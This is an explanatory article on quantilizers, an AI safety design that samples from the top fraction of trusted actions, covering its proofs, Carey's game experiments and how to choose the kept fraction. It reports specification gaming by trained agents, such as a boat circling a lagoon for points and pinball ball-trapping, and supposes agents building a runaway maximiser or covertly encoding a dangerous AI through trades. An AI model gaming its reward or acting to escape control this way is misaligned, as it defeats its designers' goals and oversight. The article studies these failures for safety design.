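# How quantilizers choose their reward threshold and respond to extreme rewards

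## What a quantilizer does

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent that picks at random from a set of high-scoring actions. Its designers supply a score and a probability distribution over actions that they trust, such as the actions a competent person might take in the same position. The agent ranks those actions by score and picks from the top few per cent. A maximiser would instead take the highest-scoring action, however strange.

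Jessica Taylor introduced the quantilizer in 2015 while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, appeared in 2016 at the *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Much of the later discussion is on the online forum LessWrong, whose topic page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a design anyone could build. That description is fair for the very capable agents Taylor had in mind, but quantilizers can be built for small problems. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained them on three simulated games. He also noticed that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch had independently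 arrived at the same procedure in 2017, as a way for a robot to plan with a learned model of the world.

### Why the top score misleads

A quantilizer stops short of maximizing reward because of Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

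The standard example is a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to collect those points. The agent found an isolated lagoon, where it circled and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The agent did this without any malfunction, because the points for targets had, as DeepMind (2020) explained, changed the optimal policy, meaning the behaviour that earns the most reward, from racing to circling.

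Designers accept scores like this because the thing they care about often takes a lot of work to measure. OpenAI gives the example of a language model's answers, which people must check carefully to judge how helpful or accurate they are. The company therefore trains a model to predict people's preferences and uses the prediction as a stand-in.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy can fail when it is optimized. Two of them require only a preference for high scores. In the first, called regressional, the score equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for the score also selects for the noise. Suppose the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If an action scores 6 points above average, the expected contribution is 3 points from the goal and 3 from the noise. Manheim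 and Garrabrant note that this effect occurs with any inexact measure. It is also fairly benign, since the chosen action is still better than average in expectation.

The extremal variant does more damage. Very high scores tend to occur in circumstances unlike those in which anyone checked that the score tracked the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can withstand, so a relationship between readings and storm damage learned in ordinary weather no longer holds in a gale. Similarly, when the boat is raced normally, points and progress round the course rise together because the targets line the route, but in the lagoon the two are unrelated.

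How bad this gets depends on how large the errors can be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure, and that with long tails, optimising the measure can lead to worse results on the goal. The problem also arises in best-of-n, a common way to get better answers from a language model by drawing n answers and returning the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that the score may match real quality only on typical answers, and that the highest-scoring of many answers may not be typical. A quantilizer is meant to keep using the score while choosing mostly typical actions.

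### The definition

The *proxy reward*, U, is the score that the agent is given and uses to rank actions. The *true reward* is how good an action is by the designers' standard, which the agent does not observe. *Cost* is the harm that the proxy reward leaves out, so true reward equals proxy reward minus cost. Cost is zero or positive unless stated otherwise. Taylor gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Profit is the proxy reward, and the crash is a cost.

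An "action" can be a single move or an entire plan. In Carey's games, an action is a strategy for the whole game. When an action's result is uncertain, the quantilizer ranks the action by its expected proxy reward.

The *base distribution* is the trusted distribution over actions from which the agent selects. It might weight each action by how likely a person would be to take it. Carey, for example, used recorded human play. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent whose task is to reduce cancer rates. The agent could succeed by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. The proxy reward may rank this plan highly, but a base distribution built from human behaviour gives it almost no probability, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it.

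Two further quantities fix the choice. The *kept fraction*, q, is the share of the base distribution's probability, counted from the highest proxy reward down, that the quantilizer samples from. The *reward threshold*, M, is the proxy reward at the lower edge of that share. In Carey's formulation, M is the smallest number for which the base distribution gives probability at most q to proxy rewards above it:

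M = min { m : P(U > m) ≤ q }

The agent then chooses as follows:

- An action with proxy reward above M gets its base probability divided by q.
- Actions with proxy reward exactly M get whatever probability remains, which is 1 − P(U > M)/q.
- An action with proxy reward below M gets zero.

Dividing by q scales up the kept probabilities so that, together with the remainder, they add to one. The second line is needed because each action has a discrete amount of probability, and the cut at q will often fall partway through one action's amount.

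### One hundred plans

Suppose there are 100 equally likely plans, numbered 1 to 100, each with a proxy reward equal to its number, and q is 0.05. Five plans score above 95, and their total base probability is 0.05. Six score above 94, and their total of 0.06 exceeds q, so the threshold M is 95. The agent picks each of plans 96 to 100 with probability 0.2, which is its base probability of 0.01 divided by q. These probabilities add up to 1, leaving none for plan 95, so the lowest proxy reward the agent can obtain is 96 even though M is 95.

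With a slightly larger q of 0.055, the threshold is still 95. Plans 96 to 100 now each get a probability of 0.01/0.055, or about 0.182, for a total of about 0.909. Plan 95 gets the remaining 0.091, half the probability of each plan above it, because only half of its base probability falls inside the kept fraction.

Suppose plan 100 owes its score to an error and is actually a disaster. A maximiser always picks it, someone drawing from the base distribution picks it one time in a hundred, and the quantilizer with q = 0.05 picks it one time in five. The *probability ratio* is the agent's probability of taking an action divided by the action's base probability, which is 20 for the quantilizer here. It never exceeds 1/q. For actions above the threshold, this follows from the division by q. For actions at the threshold, Carey's proof uses the fact that the actions at or above M hold at least q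 of the base probability, so the probability left for actions at the threshold is at most their own base probability divided by q. Taylor used this bound to derive a limit on the agent's expected cost.

The same plans show how q moves the agent between two familiar kinds of behaviour.

| Kept fraction q | Plans the agent may pick | Probability of each | Probability ratio | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
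| 1 | 1 to 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 50.5 |
| 0.5 | 51 to 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 75.5 |
| 0.1 | 91 to 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 95.5 |
| 0.05 | 96 to 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 98 |
| 0.01 | 100 only | 1 | 100 | 100 |

At q = 1, the agent imitates, drawing from the base distribution and ignoring the proxy reward. The formula for M fails in this case because every number satisfies the condition and there is no smallest one, so Carey sets M to the lowest available proxy reward. As q approaches zero, the agent becomes a maximiser over the actions with nonzero base probability. Actions with base probability zero keep probability zero at every q. With these 100 plans, lowering q below 0.01 makes no further difference.

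Real base distributions are less even, and much of the protection comes from that unevenness. OpenAI noted that the vast majority of people playing the boat race would try to complete the course. Suppose that one human game in a thousand is spent circling in the lagoon, and that such games score in the top 5 per cent. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 then circles with probability 0.001/0.05, or once in fifty games, and in the other forty-nine it plays high-scoring games of the kinds people normally play.

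A quantilizer also needs a rule for ties. Suppose the ten best plans all score 100 and q is still 0.05. No plan scores above 100, so M is 100 and all of the probability is remainder. Carey allows tied actions to be ranked in any order, so five of the ten plans get probability 0.2 each and the other five get none. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, divide the remainder in proportion to base probability, so each of the ten plans gets 0.1. The average proxy reward is the same either way. The proportional rule seems better if one of the tied plans might be harmful, because under Carey's rule an arbitrary ordering could double the chance of picking that plan.

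### Satisficers and quantile maximisers

In decision theory, a satisficer accepts any action that is "good enough", meaning that its score reaches some minimum level. MIRI presents quantilization as a way of making that idea precise. The two rules can accept the same actions. For example, a satisficer with a minimum proxy reward of 96 accepts plans 96 to 100, the same five plans that the quantilizer keeps.

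But a satisficer may choose any of the five plans. It could choose plan 100 every time, and if plan 100 is the disaster, it does exactly as badly as a maximiser. The quantilizer must choose among the five at random, in proportion to their probabilities under the base distribution. If every plan's score fell by 10 points, the satisficer would find none acceptable, while the quantilizer would still choose among the same five.

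A well-known objection to satisficers is that one might build a maximiser. A machine that pushes the score as high as possible is an excellent way to reach a minimum score, so the satisficer's rule permits building one. Taylor replies that building a maximiser is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution gives a one-in-a-million chance to "build a maximiser and let it take over", a quantilizer with q = 0.05 does so with probability at most 20 in a million, however high the expected score. This protection depends on the base distribution: if the people whose behaviour it is based on often delegated to powerful optimisers, the quantilizer would too, possibly up to twenty times as often.

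MIRI acknowledges that an agent that avoids extraordinary strategies gives up some of their benefits along with their risks. If plan 100 really is the best plan, the quantilizer still picks a different one four times out of five.

Economics has a model with a name similar to the quantilizer's. In *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, Rostek (2010) studies a person who judges each action by a chosen quantile of its possible outcomes, such as the median, and takes the action for which that quantile is highest. *Quantile* there refers to the possible outcomes of a single action, whereas in a quantilizer it refers to an action's place in the ranking of all the actions.

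Suppose someone must choose between a plan that pays 50 for certain and a gamble that pays 90 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Someone who maximises the median takes the gamble, because its median is 90. Someone who maximises the lower quartile takes the certain 50, because the gamble's lower quartile is zero. Maximising the lowest or highest quantile means considering only the worst or best possible outcome, respectively. *QUOTA* (2018) applies this idea to machine learning, with an agent that learns which quantile to use. These rules express an attitude to risk, but they all still take the top-ranked action. None includes a base distribution, so an action that no person would take is as eligible as any other.

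## The limit on expected cost and the assumptions behind it

The main argument for quantilizers is that they limit expected harm however wrong the proxy reward is. Suppose that no action has a negative cost, and that an action drawn from the base distribution has an expected cost of at most k, the *base cost*. Then a quantilizer's expected cost is at most k/q, even if its designers don't know which actions are costly. In MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, an agent that picks from the top 10 per cent of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1 per cent at most 100 times.

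### Proving the limit

The proof starts from the cap of 1/q on the probability ratio. Write P(a) for the base probability of an action a and Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of taking it. The cap is then

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

It also holds under Turner and Tadepalli's rule for ties, which gives an action at the threshold

Q(a) = [P(a)/P(U = M)] × [(q − P(U > M))/q]

The actions with U ≥ M have a total base probability of at least q, so q − P(U > M) is at most P(U = M), and Q(a) is again at most P(a)/q.

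To get from probabilities to costs, multiply both sides by the cost c(a) of each action and add up:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ P(a)c(a)/q = E_P[c]/q ≤ k/q

Here E_Q is the average under the quantilizer and E_P is the average under the base distribution. The first inequality requires c(a) to be zero or positive for every action, because multiplying by a negative c(a) would reverse it. The proxy reward does not appear in this step, so the limit would hold even if someone designed the proxy reward to rank the most harmful actions highest.

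The hundred equally likely plans show when a quantilizer's expected cost reaches the limit. Suppose plan 100 is a disaster with a cost of 1,000 and the other plans have no cost. The base cost is then 10. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 picks plan 100 one time in five, so its expected cost is 200, which is exactly 10/0.05. A maximiser's cost is 1,000. If the disaster were plan 50 instead, the base cost would still be 10, but the quantilizer's cost would be zero because it would never pick that plan. If every plan had a cost of 10, the quantilizer's cost would be 10, the same as the base cost.

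The limit applies to an average, and a one-in-five chance of disaster may be intolerable even if the average looks acceptable. For irreversible harms, it makes more sense to apply the limit directly to probabilities. If a set of actions has total base probability p, the quantilizer picks from that set with probability at most p/q, which is reassuring only if p is much smaller than q.

### Why no other strategy does better

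Any strategy whose probability ratios stay at or below 1/q obeys the same limit, including imitation. Taylor's optimality theorem shows that if the designers know k and nothing else about the cost, no strategy gets more expected proxy reward than the quantilizer for the same worst-case expected cost.

Suppose an adversary knows a strategy's probabilities and can put cost on any actions, as long as the base distribution's expected cost is k. The adversary does the most harm by putting all of the cost on the action with the highest probability ratio, r. If that action has base probability p, its cost can be as high as k/p. The agent takes it with probability rp, so the expected cost is rp × k/p, or rk. The proof above, with r in place of 1/q, shows that no other arrangement can exceed this. The worst-case expected cost is therefore at most k/q exactly when every probability ratio is at most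 1/q.

The remaining problem is to maximize expected proxy reward when no action a may have a probability above P(a)/q. The solution is to give each action its maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities add up to 1. The base probabilities of these actions then add up to q (counting only part of the last action if necessary), so this strategy is the quantilizer. Any other strategy gives some probability to a lower-ranked action while a higher-ranked one is still below its maximum. Moving that probability to the higher-ranked action raises the expected proxy reward, or leaves it the same if the two actions are tied.

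Choosing at random also limits the harm this adversary can cause. If an agent always takes one action whose base probability is p, its probability ratio for that action is 1/p and its worst-case cost is k/p. With 100 equally likely plans, the worst-case cost is 100k whichever plan the agent chooses, and with a million plans it is a million times k. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 has a worst-case cost of 20k in both cases, because the number of actions it chooses among grows with the number available. Carey points out that when the actions form a continuum, each action has base probability zero, so the worst-case cost of always taking the same one has no limit.

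This rules out scoring each action by a weighted sum of its proxy reward and its resemblance to human behaviour and then taking the top scorer, because such an agent still ends up on a single action. As far as Carey knew, the published methods for combining imitation with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward) were all variations on this weighted sum. He warns that their losses can be arbitrarily severe when the reward is wrong. An agent penalised for KL divergence, the average logarithm of the probability ratio, does randomise, but the average can be low even when the ratio for one rare action is very high.

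An action with zero probability under the base distribution is worse still, because the adversary can give it any cost without changing the base cost. A strategy with even a small chance of taking that action therefore has no limit on its expected cost.

The adversary represents the designers' ignorance and need not be a real opponent. Designers who know more than k can do better than a quantilizer. If they know that plan 100 is the disaster and the other plans are harmless, they should have the agent take plan 99. It then earns 99 without causing the disaster, while the quantilizer earns an average of 98 and causes the disaster one time in five. k is also hard to estimate. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes quantilization as appealing because it lets designers trust a class of actions without trusting any individual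 one, but raises the question of how anyone would estimate the expected error.

The expected true reward is at least the expected proxy reward minus the limit, or E_Q[U] − k/q. With the disaster at plan 100 and q = 0.05, this guarantee is 98 − 200 = −102. If doing nothing has a true reward of zero, Taylor's rule is to act only when the guarantee is positive, so this quantilizer should do nothing. Raising q to 0.5 makes the guarantee 75.5 − 20 = 55.5, so the agent should act.

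### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

Carey relaxes the earlier assumption that the proxy reward can overrate an action but never underrate it. He defines true reward as U(a) + I(a), where I is an unknown *implicit reward* covering everything the designers care about but did not write down. Cost is therefore −I(a). The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and Carey requires their average implicit reward to be at least −k. He reasons that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but must then get it right when demonstrating the task. For example, someone who teaches a robot to dust and forgets to mention the vases should not break many while demonstrating.

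The goal is then to find the strategy with the best guaranteed true reward across all the implicit rewards consistent with the demonstrations. Which strategy that is depends on how good and how bad the hidden effects of a single action can be.

Suppose first that there is a ceiling: no action's implicit reward exceeds c, where c is zero or positive. The derivation reuses the original proof. Let an action's *shortfall* be c − I(a), the distance by which it misses the ceiling. A shortfall is never negative, so it behaves like a cost. Its average under the base distribution is at most c + k, and so its average under the quantilizer is at most (c + k)/q. Therefore

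E_Q[I] ≥ c − (c + k)/q = −k/q + c(q − 1)/q

and adding the proxy reward gives Carey's guarantee:

E_Q[U + I] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q + c(q − 1)/q

With c = 0, this is Taylor's result. With c above zero and q below 1, the last term is negative, so the possibility of hidden benefits makes the guarantee worse. This happens because benefits from some plans can offset harms from others in the average. In the hundred-plan example with k = 1 and c = 10, if plans 1 to 99 each have an implicit reward of 10, plan 100 can have an implicit reward as low as −1,090 while the average over all the plans is still only −1. The quantilizer with q = 0.05 picks plan 100 one time in five, so its average implicit reward is 0.2 × (−1,090) + 0.8 × 10 = −210. The formula also gives −20 − 190 = −210.

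Quantilizers are still optimal when there is a ceiling. Carey shows that for every strategy that stays within the demonstrated actions, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good. That quantilizer may be the one with q = 1, which is plain imitation.

Now suppose an action's hidden effects can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −c. A maximiser is then guaranteed at least the highest proxy reward minus c, and an imitator at least the average proxy reward of the demonstrations minus k. The larger of these is the best guarantee any strategy can have. Carey proves this by splitting a strategy into a part that copies the base distribution and a part that does something else. The adversary can hold the first part to the imitator's guarantee and the second to no more than the maximiser's, so the strategy as a whole is guaranteed at most a weighted average of the two. Carey writes that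 this average cannot be greater than either guarantee, which is too strong, since a weighted average can exceed the smaller of two numbers. His conclusion still holds because the average cannot exceed the larger.

If the worst possible mistake is small, the agent may as well go for the top score and accept the mistake, but copying people is safer if the mistake is large. A quantilizer that ignores most of the plans gets neither the top score nor the safety of copying people. The adversary can give every plan the quantilizer might choose the worst permitted implicit reward, and balance the average by giving an enormous positive implicit reward to a plan the quantilizer never chooses.

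If implicit reward has neither a floor nor a ceiling, only an imitator still has a guarantee, because its average implicit reward is by assumption at least −k. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the base distribution does, and another less often. The adversary can put a large hidden harm on the first action and a hidden benefit on the second, sized so that they cancel in the demonstrations but leave the agent with a net loss. It can make this loss arbitrarily large by scaling both up. This works against a quantilizer with q = 0.99 as well as against a maximiser, even when k is zero.

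The table gives the guaranteed true reward for the hundred plans with k = 1.

| Implicit reward of any one plan | Imitator | Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | 49.5 | 78 | 0 |
| At most 1 | 49.5 | 59 | −99 |
| At most 10 | 49.5 | −112 | −990 |
| At least −30 | 49.5 | 68 | 70 |
| At least −80 | 49.5 | 18 | 20 |
| Anything | 49.5 | None | None |

The imitator's figure never changes, because its guarantee depends only on k. For the quantilizer a small ceiling does real damage: its guarantee falls below the imitator's once c passes 1.5. (A quantilizer with a larger q would hold out for longer.)

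The result in the last row depends largely on what k measures, so it does not show that quantilizers are useless wherever actions can have large hidden benefits and harms. In Carey's framework, k limits the *net* effect, after hidden benefits have offset hidden harms. If the designers can instead limit the average harm on its own, counting each beneficial plan as zero, then harm is never negative, Taylor's proof applies unchanged, and the quantilizer again loses at most k/q. For example, if plan 1 has an implicit reward of 1,000 and plan 100 has −1,000, the net effect is zero but the average harm is 10. The limit for q = 0.05 is then 200, which is exactly what the quantilizer loses.

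The expected harm may be enormous when it is counted without the offsetting benefits. Almost anything a person does has remote consequences. Leaving the house a minute later changes who meets whom, and over decades the effects may be very good or very bad. People cannot predict these effects, so they roughly cancel out. A sufficiently capable agent might predict them, and a choice that looks ordinary could then carry a large expected harm or benefit. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In the worst case, the agent could keep most of the harms and few of the benefits that used to balance them. But if the hidden effects are unrelated to the proxy reward, selecting on that reward does not change their average.

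### One choice or many

The limit also applies only to an agent that chooses once. MIRI mentions repeated games as another setting in which quantilizers do badly. This is because the increases in probability multiply when an agent quantilizes afresh each day. With q = 0.05, it can make a particular action 20 times as likely each day, a particular pair of actions 400 times as likely over two days, and a particular sequence of n actions 20 to the power n times as likely over n days.

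If the total cost is the sum of the daily costs, this does no harm. Each day's expected cost is at most k/q, so the total is still at most 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost. But the bound can fail when the harm comes from a combination of actions. Taylor's example is a trading program that either buys or sells one share every minute, where the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. An agent could write the code of a dangerous AI through its trades without making any single trade more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. Anyone who assumed that costs add up would judge this agent to be at most twice as costly as random trading. The example is contrived, and an agent that quantilized each trade separately would not produce the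 code, but it shows that the assumption of additive costs can lead to a large underestimate of the harm.

It is safer to treat the whole sequence as one action. The agent ranks complete sequences by total proxy reward and picks from the top fraction q. This restores the limit of 1/q on how many times more likely any sequence can become than under the base distribution, but it lowers the average proxy reward. For example, suppose an agent picks two numbers in turn, each between 0 and 1 with a uniform base distribution, and its proxy reward is their sum. Quantilizing each number separately with q = 1/8 gives an average total of 1.875, but makes some pairs 64 times as likely. Quantilizing the pair with the same q gives an average total of about 1.67 and makes no pair more than 8 times as likely.

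An intermediate case arises when harm builds up state by state, as a penalty for each situation the agent passes through. The share of time the agent spends in any one state then needs a limit relative to the share a trusted policy would spend there. For a finite Markov decision process (the standard model of an agent moving among a fixed set of states) with known rules, an algorithm can find the best policy that meets this limit in polynomial time, so the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary maximisation.

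### Three games

Carey adapted his three simulated games from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments, and gave the agents a proxy reward that differed from the true one.

| Game | Human games | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far to the right the car is, at each time step | −1 for each time step | Stayed on the right-hand hill and did not go to the finish |
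| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean over the game | Duration of the game plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | In-game score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

In Mountain Car, a car sits in a valley between two hills and has to reach a finishing line on the right. Reaching the line ends the game and stops the proxy reward, so the car can collect more by stopping just short. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. Forward lean was a sensible proxy for good hopping because other researchers had rewarded leaning at the ankle when training simulated walkers, and because it was associated with better performance in the human games. The pinball trick was already known and is a good way to score. Carey assumed that the designer disliked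 it, and used a weight λ on the penalty to express how much.

Carey played the human games of Mountain Car himself. For Hopper, he played 1,462 games and a student volunteer played 2,273, over about four hours in all. These figures add up to 3,735, which is 100 fewer than the stated total. The human pinball games came from the Atari Grand Challenge, an existing dataset of human play.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded games by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy the moves in those games. He compared the quantilizers with two baselines, an imitator trained the same way on all of the recorded games and a maximiser trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy reward. The maximiser used a different standard algorithm for each game (SARSA, PPO and Rainbow). Carey gives inconsistent values of q, between 0.125 and 0.5 in the description of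 the method but 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 in the caption to the results, which also lists five training runs. The caption is probably right, since his discussion of the results also refers to q = 0.01.

The maximisers gamed the proxy in all three games, earning high proxy rewards but low true ones, and the quantilizers beat them every time. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore holds for only one of the two baselines. In those two games, the imitator must have beaten the maximiser by more than the quantilizers did. Most of the protection there seems to have come from copying people, and selecting their high-scoring games slightly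 reduced it.

These results are nearly the opposite of what the theory suggests. Of the three games, only Video Pinball meets the theorem's condition, because the penalty for using the bumpers can only lower the true reward, so the implicit reward can't exceed zero. Carey treats the implicit reward in Mountain Car and Hopper as having no upper limit, so a quantilizer has no guarantee in either game, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper.

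The Hopper result is compatible with the guarantee, which describes the worst implicit reward consistent with the demonstrations. Hopper's implicit reward was far from the worst. The people who leaned forward most also tended to hop well, so by choosing the games with the most lean, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 copied good players. Carey expected this, and he suggests that quantilization may help well beyond the cases with a guarantee when the true reward is close to the proxy. The correlation between leaning and hopping well didn't help the maximiser, which could lean in ways that no human player had tried.

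In Mountain Car, the proxy reward rose as q fell, so the selection worked as intended, but the true reward did not rise. This is probably because a player who lingers on the right-hand slope collects more proxy reward than one who drives straight to the finish, so the top-ranked games included slow ones.

Video Pinball went wrong in a different way. Carey found no clear trend in proxy reward as q changed. An exact quantilizer could not produce this result, because narrowing the selection to higher-ranked actions can never lower the average proxy reward. The trained agents must therefore have differed from the quantilizers that the theorem describes. Carey names two possible sources of error: the agents had only a sample of games from the base distribution, and the networks only approximated the selected part of it. Both errors were probably largest in pinball. With q = 0.01, the top share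 of 380 games is about four games, from which a large network had to learn to play using screen images. In Hopper, the top share is about 38 games, and the network was much smaller.

Copying moves also weakens the link to the proof, even with plenty of data. The cap on the probability ratio applies to an agent that draws a whole strategy from the kept fraction. A network trained on the kept games produces its own sequence of moves in each new game, and may reach positions that no player reached. The Hopper agent departed further from the proof because it did not draw its moves at random from the network's predictions. People could push each of the robot's three joints one way or the other, or leave it alone, and the agent applied the average of the predicted pushes. If the network gave equal probability to a push in either direction, the joint stayed still, which might be something no player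 had done.

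## Choosing what fraction of actions to keep

No single kept fraction was best in all three of Carey's games, and he could compare fractions only because he knew the true reward. Designers who don't know it must choose the fraction, q, beforehand. They can base the choice on the harm they are willing to tolerate, the best true reward they can guarantee, or evidence about how well the proxy reward predicts the true reward of ordinary actions.

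### A cost budget

Suppose the designers will accept an expected cost of at most C. A quantilizer's expected cost is at most k/q, so it stays within this budget if

q ≥ k/C

Lowering q never lowers the average proxy reward, so designers should choose the smallest fraction the budget allows, q = k/C. With a base cost k of 0.15 and a budget C of 3, q is 0.05. If C is smaller than k, no fraction meets the condition, and even imitation might exceed the budget. *Embedded Agency* contains the same rule, with k as the average amount by which the proxy overestimates an action.

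The rule also works for probabilities. If one base action in a million is a disaster and the designers will tolerate a one in ten thousand chance of disaster, q must be at least 0.01.

This rule doesn't use the proxy reward, so the designers still need to know whether a small q is worth its risk. That depends on the shape of the reward distribution. The table compares normally distributed rewards, measured in standard deviations above the mean, with rewards from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. The Pareto rewards have a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2, so the chance of a reward above x is 1/x².

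| Kept fraction q | Limit on expected cost | Average reward, normal | Average reward, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10k | 1.755 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 100k | 2.665 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 1,000k | 3.367 | 63 |

The cost limit is ten times higher in each row than in the one above. With normal rewards, each tenfold cut in q adds less to the average reward: 1.755 standard deviations for the first, 0.91 for the second and 0.70 for the third. With Pareto rewards, every tenfold cut multiplies the average reward by about 3.2. A designer therefore has little reason to set q below 1 per cent if rewards are normal, but always has a reason to lower it further if they are Pareto.

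### The best guaranteed reward

If cost and proxy reward are in the same units, the designers don't need a budget. They can choose the q with the highest guaranteed true reward, which is the average proxy reward of the kept actions minus k/q. With normally distributed proxy rewards and k = 0.01, this guarantee is 1.655 at q = 0.1, 1.665 at q = 0.01 and −6.633 at q = 0.001. The best q must lie between 0.01 and 0.1.

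The search for the strategy with the best guaranteed true reward can be limited to quantilizers. Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* credits the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy with observing that varying q traces out the Pareto frontier, the set of strategies that get the most proxy reward for each level of guaranteed loss. That strategy has to be on the frontier, so it is a quantilizer.

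A short calculation gives the best q. It is a fresh derivation from Taylor's limit, not a theorem quoted from her paper. Write u(s) for the proxy reward of the action a share s of the way down the ranking, so that u(q) is the threshold M. The guarantee is then

G(q) = (1/q) × [∫₀^q u(s) ds − k]

and its derivative is

G′(q) = [M − G(q)]/q

Widening the kept fraction slightly adds actions with proxy reward M. If M is above the current guarantee, adding them raises it, just as a new pupil with an above-average mark raises the class average. If M is below the guarantee, adding them lowers it. The best fraction is therefore the one at which M = G(q). Putting M in place of G(q) in the first equation and rearranging gives ∫₀^q [u(s) − M] ds = k, or

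E_P[max(U − M, 0)] = k

The left-hand side is the *expected excess*. This is the average number of points by which the proxy reward of an action drawn from the base distribution exceeds the threshold M, with actions at or below M counted as zero. The expected excess is zero when M is the highest available reward and grows as M falls, so the designers can lower M until the expected excess reaches k.

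For the hundred equally likely plans with k = 0.15, plans 96 to 100 exceed a threshold of 95 by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These add up to 15, so the average excess over all hundred plans is 0.15, which equals k. The best q is therefore 0.05, and its guarantee is 98 − 0.15/0.05 = 95, which equals the threshold as it should.

| Kept fraction q | Average proxy reward | Limit on expected cost | Guaranteed true reward |
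|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 0.04 | 98.5 | 3.75 | 94.75 |
| 0.05 | 98 | 3 | 95 |
| 0.06 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 95.5 | 1.5 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 75.5 | 0.3 | 75.2 |
| 1 | 50.5 | 0.15 | 50.35 |

Raising the fraction from 0.05 to 0.06 adds only plan 95, whose score equals the guarantee, so the guarantee stays the same. The larger fraction seems better because it depends less on k being right.

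Taylor's rule is that the agent should act only if its guarantee is higher than the value of doing nothing. At the best q, the guarantee equals the threshold M, so the agent should act only if M is higher than that value. The condition for the best q doesn't cover two extreme cases. If k is zero, the agent should take the top action. If k is so large that the expected excess never reaches it, the agent should imitate the base distribution, and its guarantee is the average base reward minus k.

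Underestimating the base cost k does more damage than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose the designers of the hundred-plan agent believe that k is 0.15 and choose q = 0.05, but k is really 1.5. Their true guarantee is then 98 − 30 = 68, about 15 points less than the 83 they could have had with q = 0.17. If they believe that k is 1.5 and choose q = 0.17, but k is really 0.15, their guarantee is about 91, which is 4 points less than the 95 they could have had with q = 0.05.

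With the Pareto rewards, the expected excess over M is 1/M, so the best threshold is 1/k and the best fraction is k². A base cost of 0.1 gives q = 0.01 and a limit on expected cost of 10. A base cost of 0.01 gives q = 0.0001 and a limit of 100. Making the base distribution ten times safer leads the designers to accept ten times as much harm in the worst case, because being more selective gains so much reward. With normal rewards, the limit falls slightly, from 0.38 standard deviations at k = 0.01 to 0.30 at k = 0.001. The expected excess depends on how high the top rewards are, so an extreme reward can also move the threshold. Designers who dislike this can also set a cost budget and use the larger of the fractions given by the rule and the budget.

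### Cuts in the wrong place

The guarantee describes the worst case, but a quantilizer's performance in practice depends on where the harmful actions rank. In a common picture, most actions are ordinary, with middling scores and little harm. A smaller group of skilled actions scores higher and also does little harm, while a very small group of exploits scores highest and does enormous harm. A good cutoff keeps the skilled actions and leaves exploits as only a small share of the actions kept.

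Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans: 900 are ordinary and score 50, 99 are skilled and score 80, and one is an exploit that scores 100 but has a cost of 1,000. The base cost is 1.

| Kept fraction q | Plans kept | Average proxy reward | Average cost | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 53.02 | 1 | 52.02 |
| 0.5 | Exploit, 99 skilled, 400 ordinary | 56.04 | 2 | 54.04 |
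| 0.1 | Exploit, 99 skilled | 80.2 | 10 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | Exploit, 9 skilled | 82 | 100 | −18 |
| 0.001 | Exploit | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

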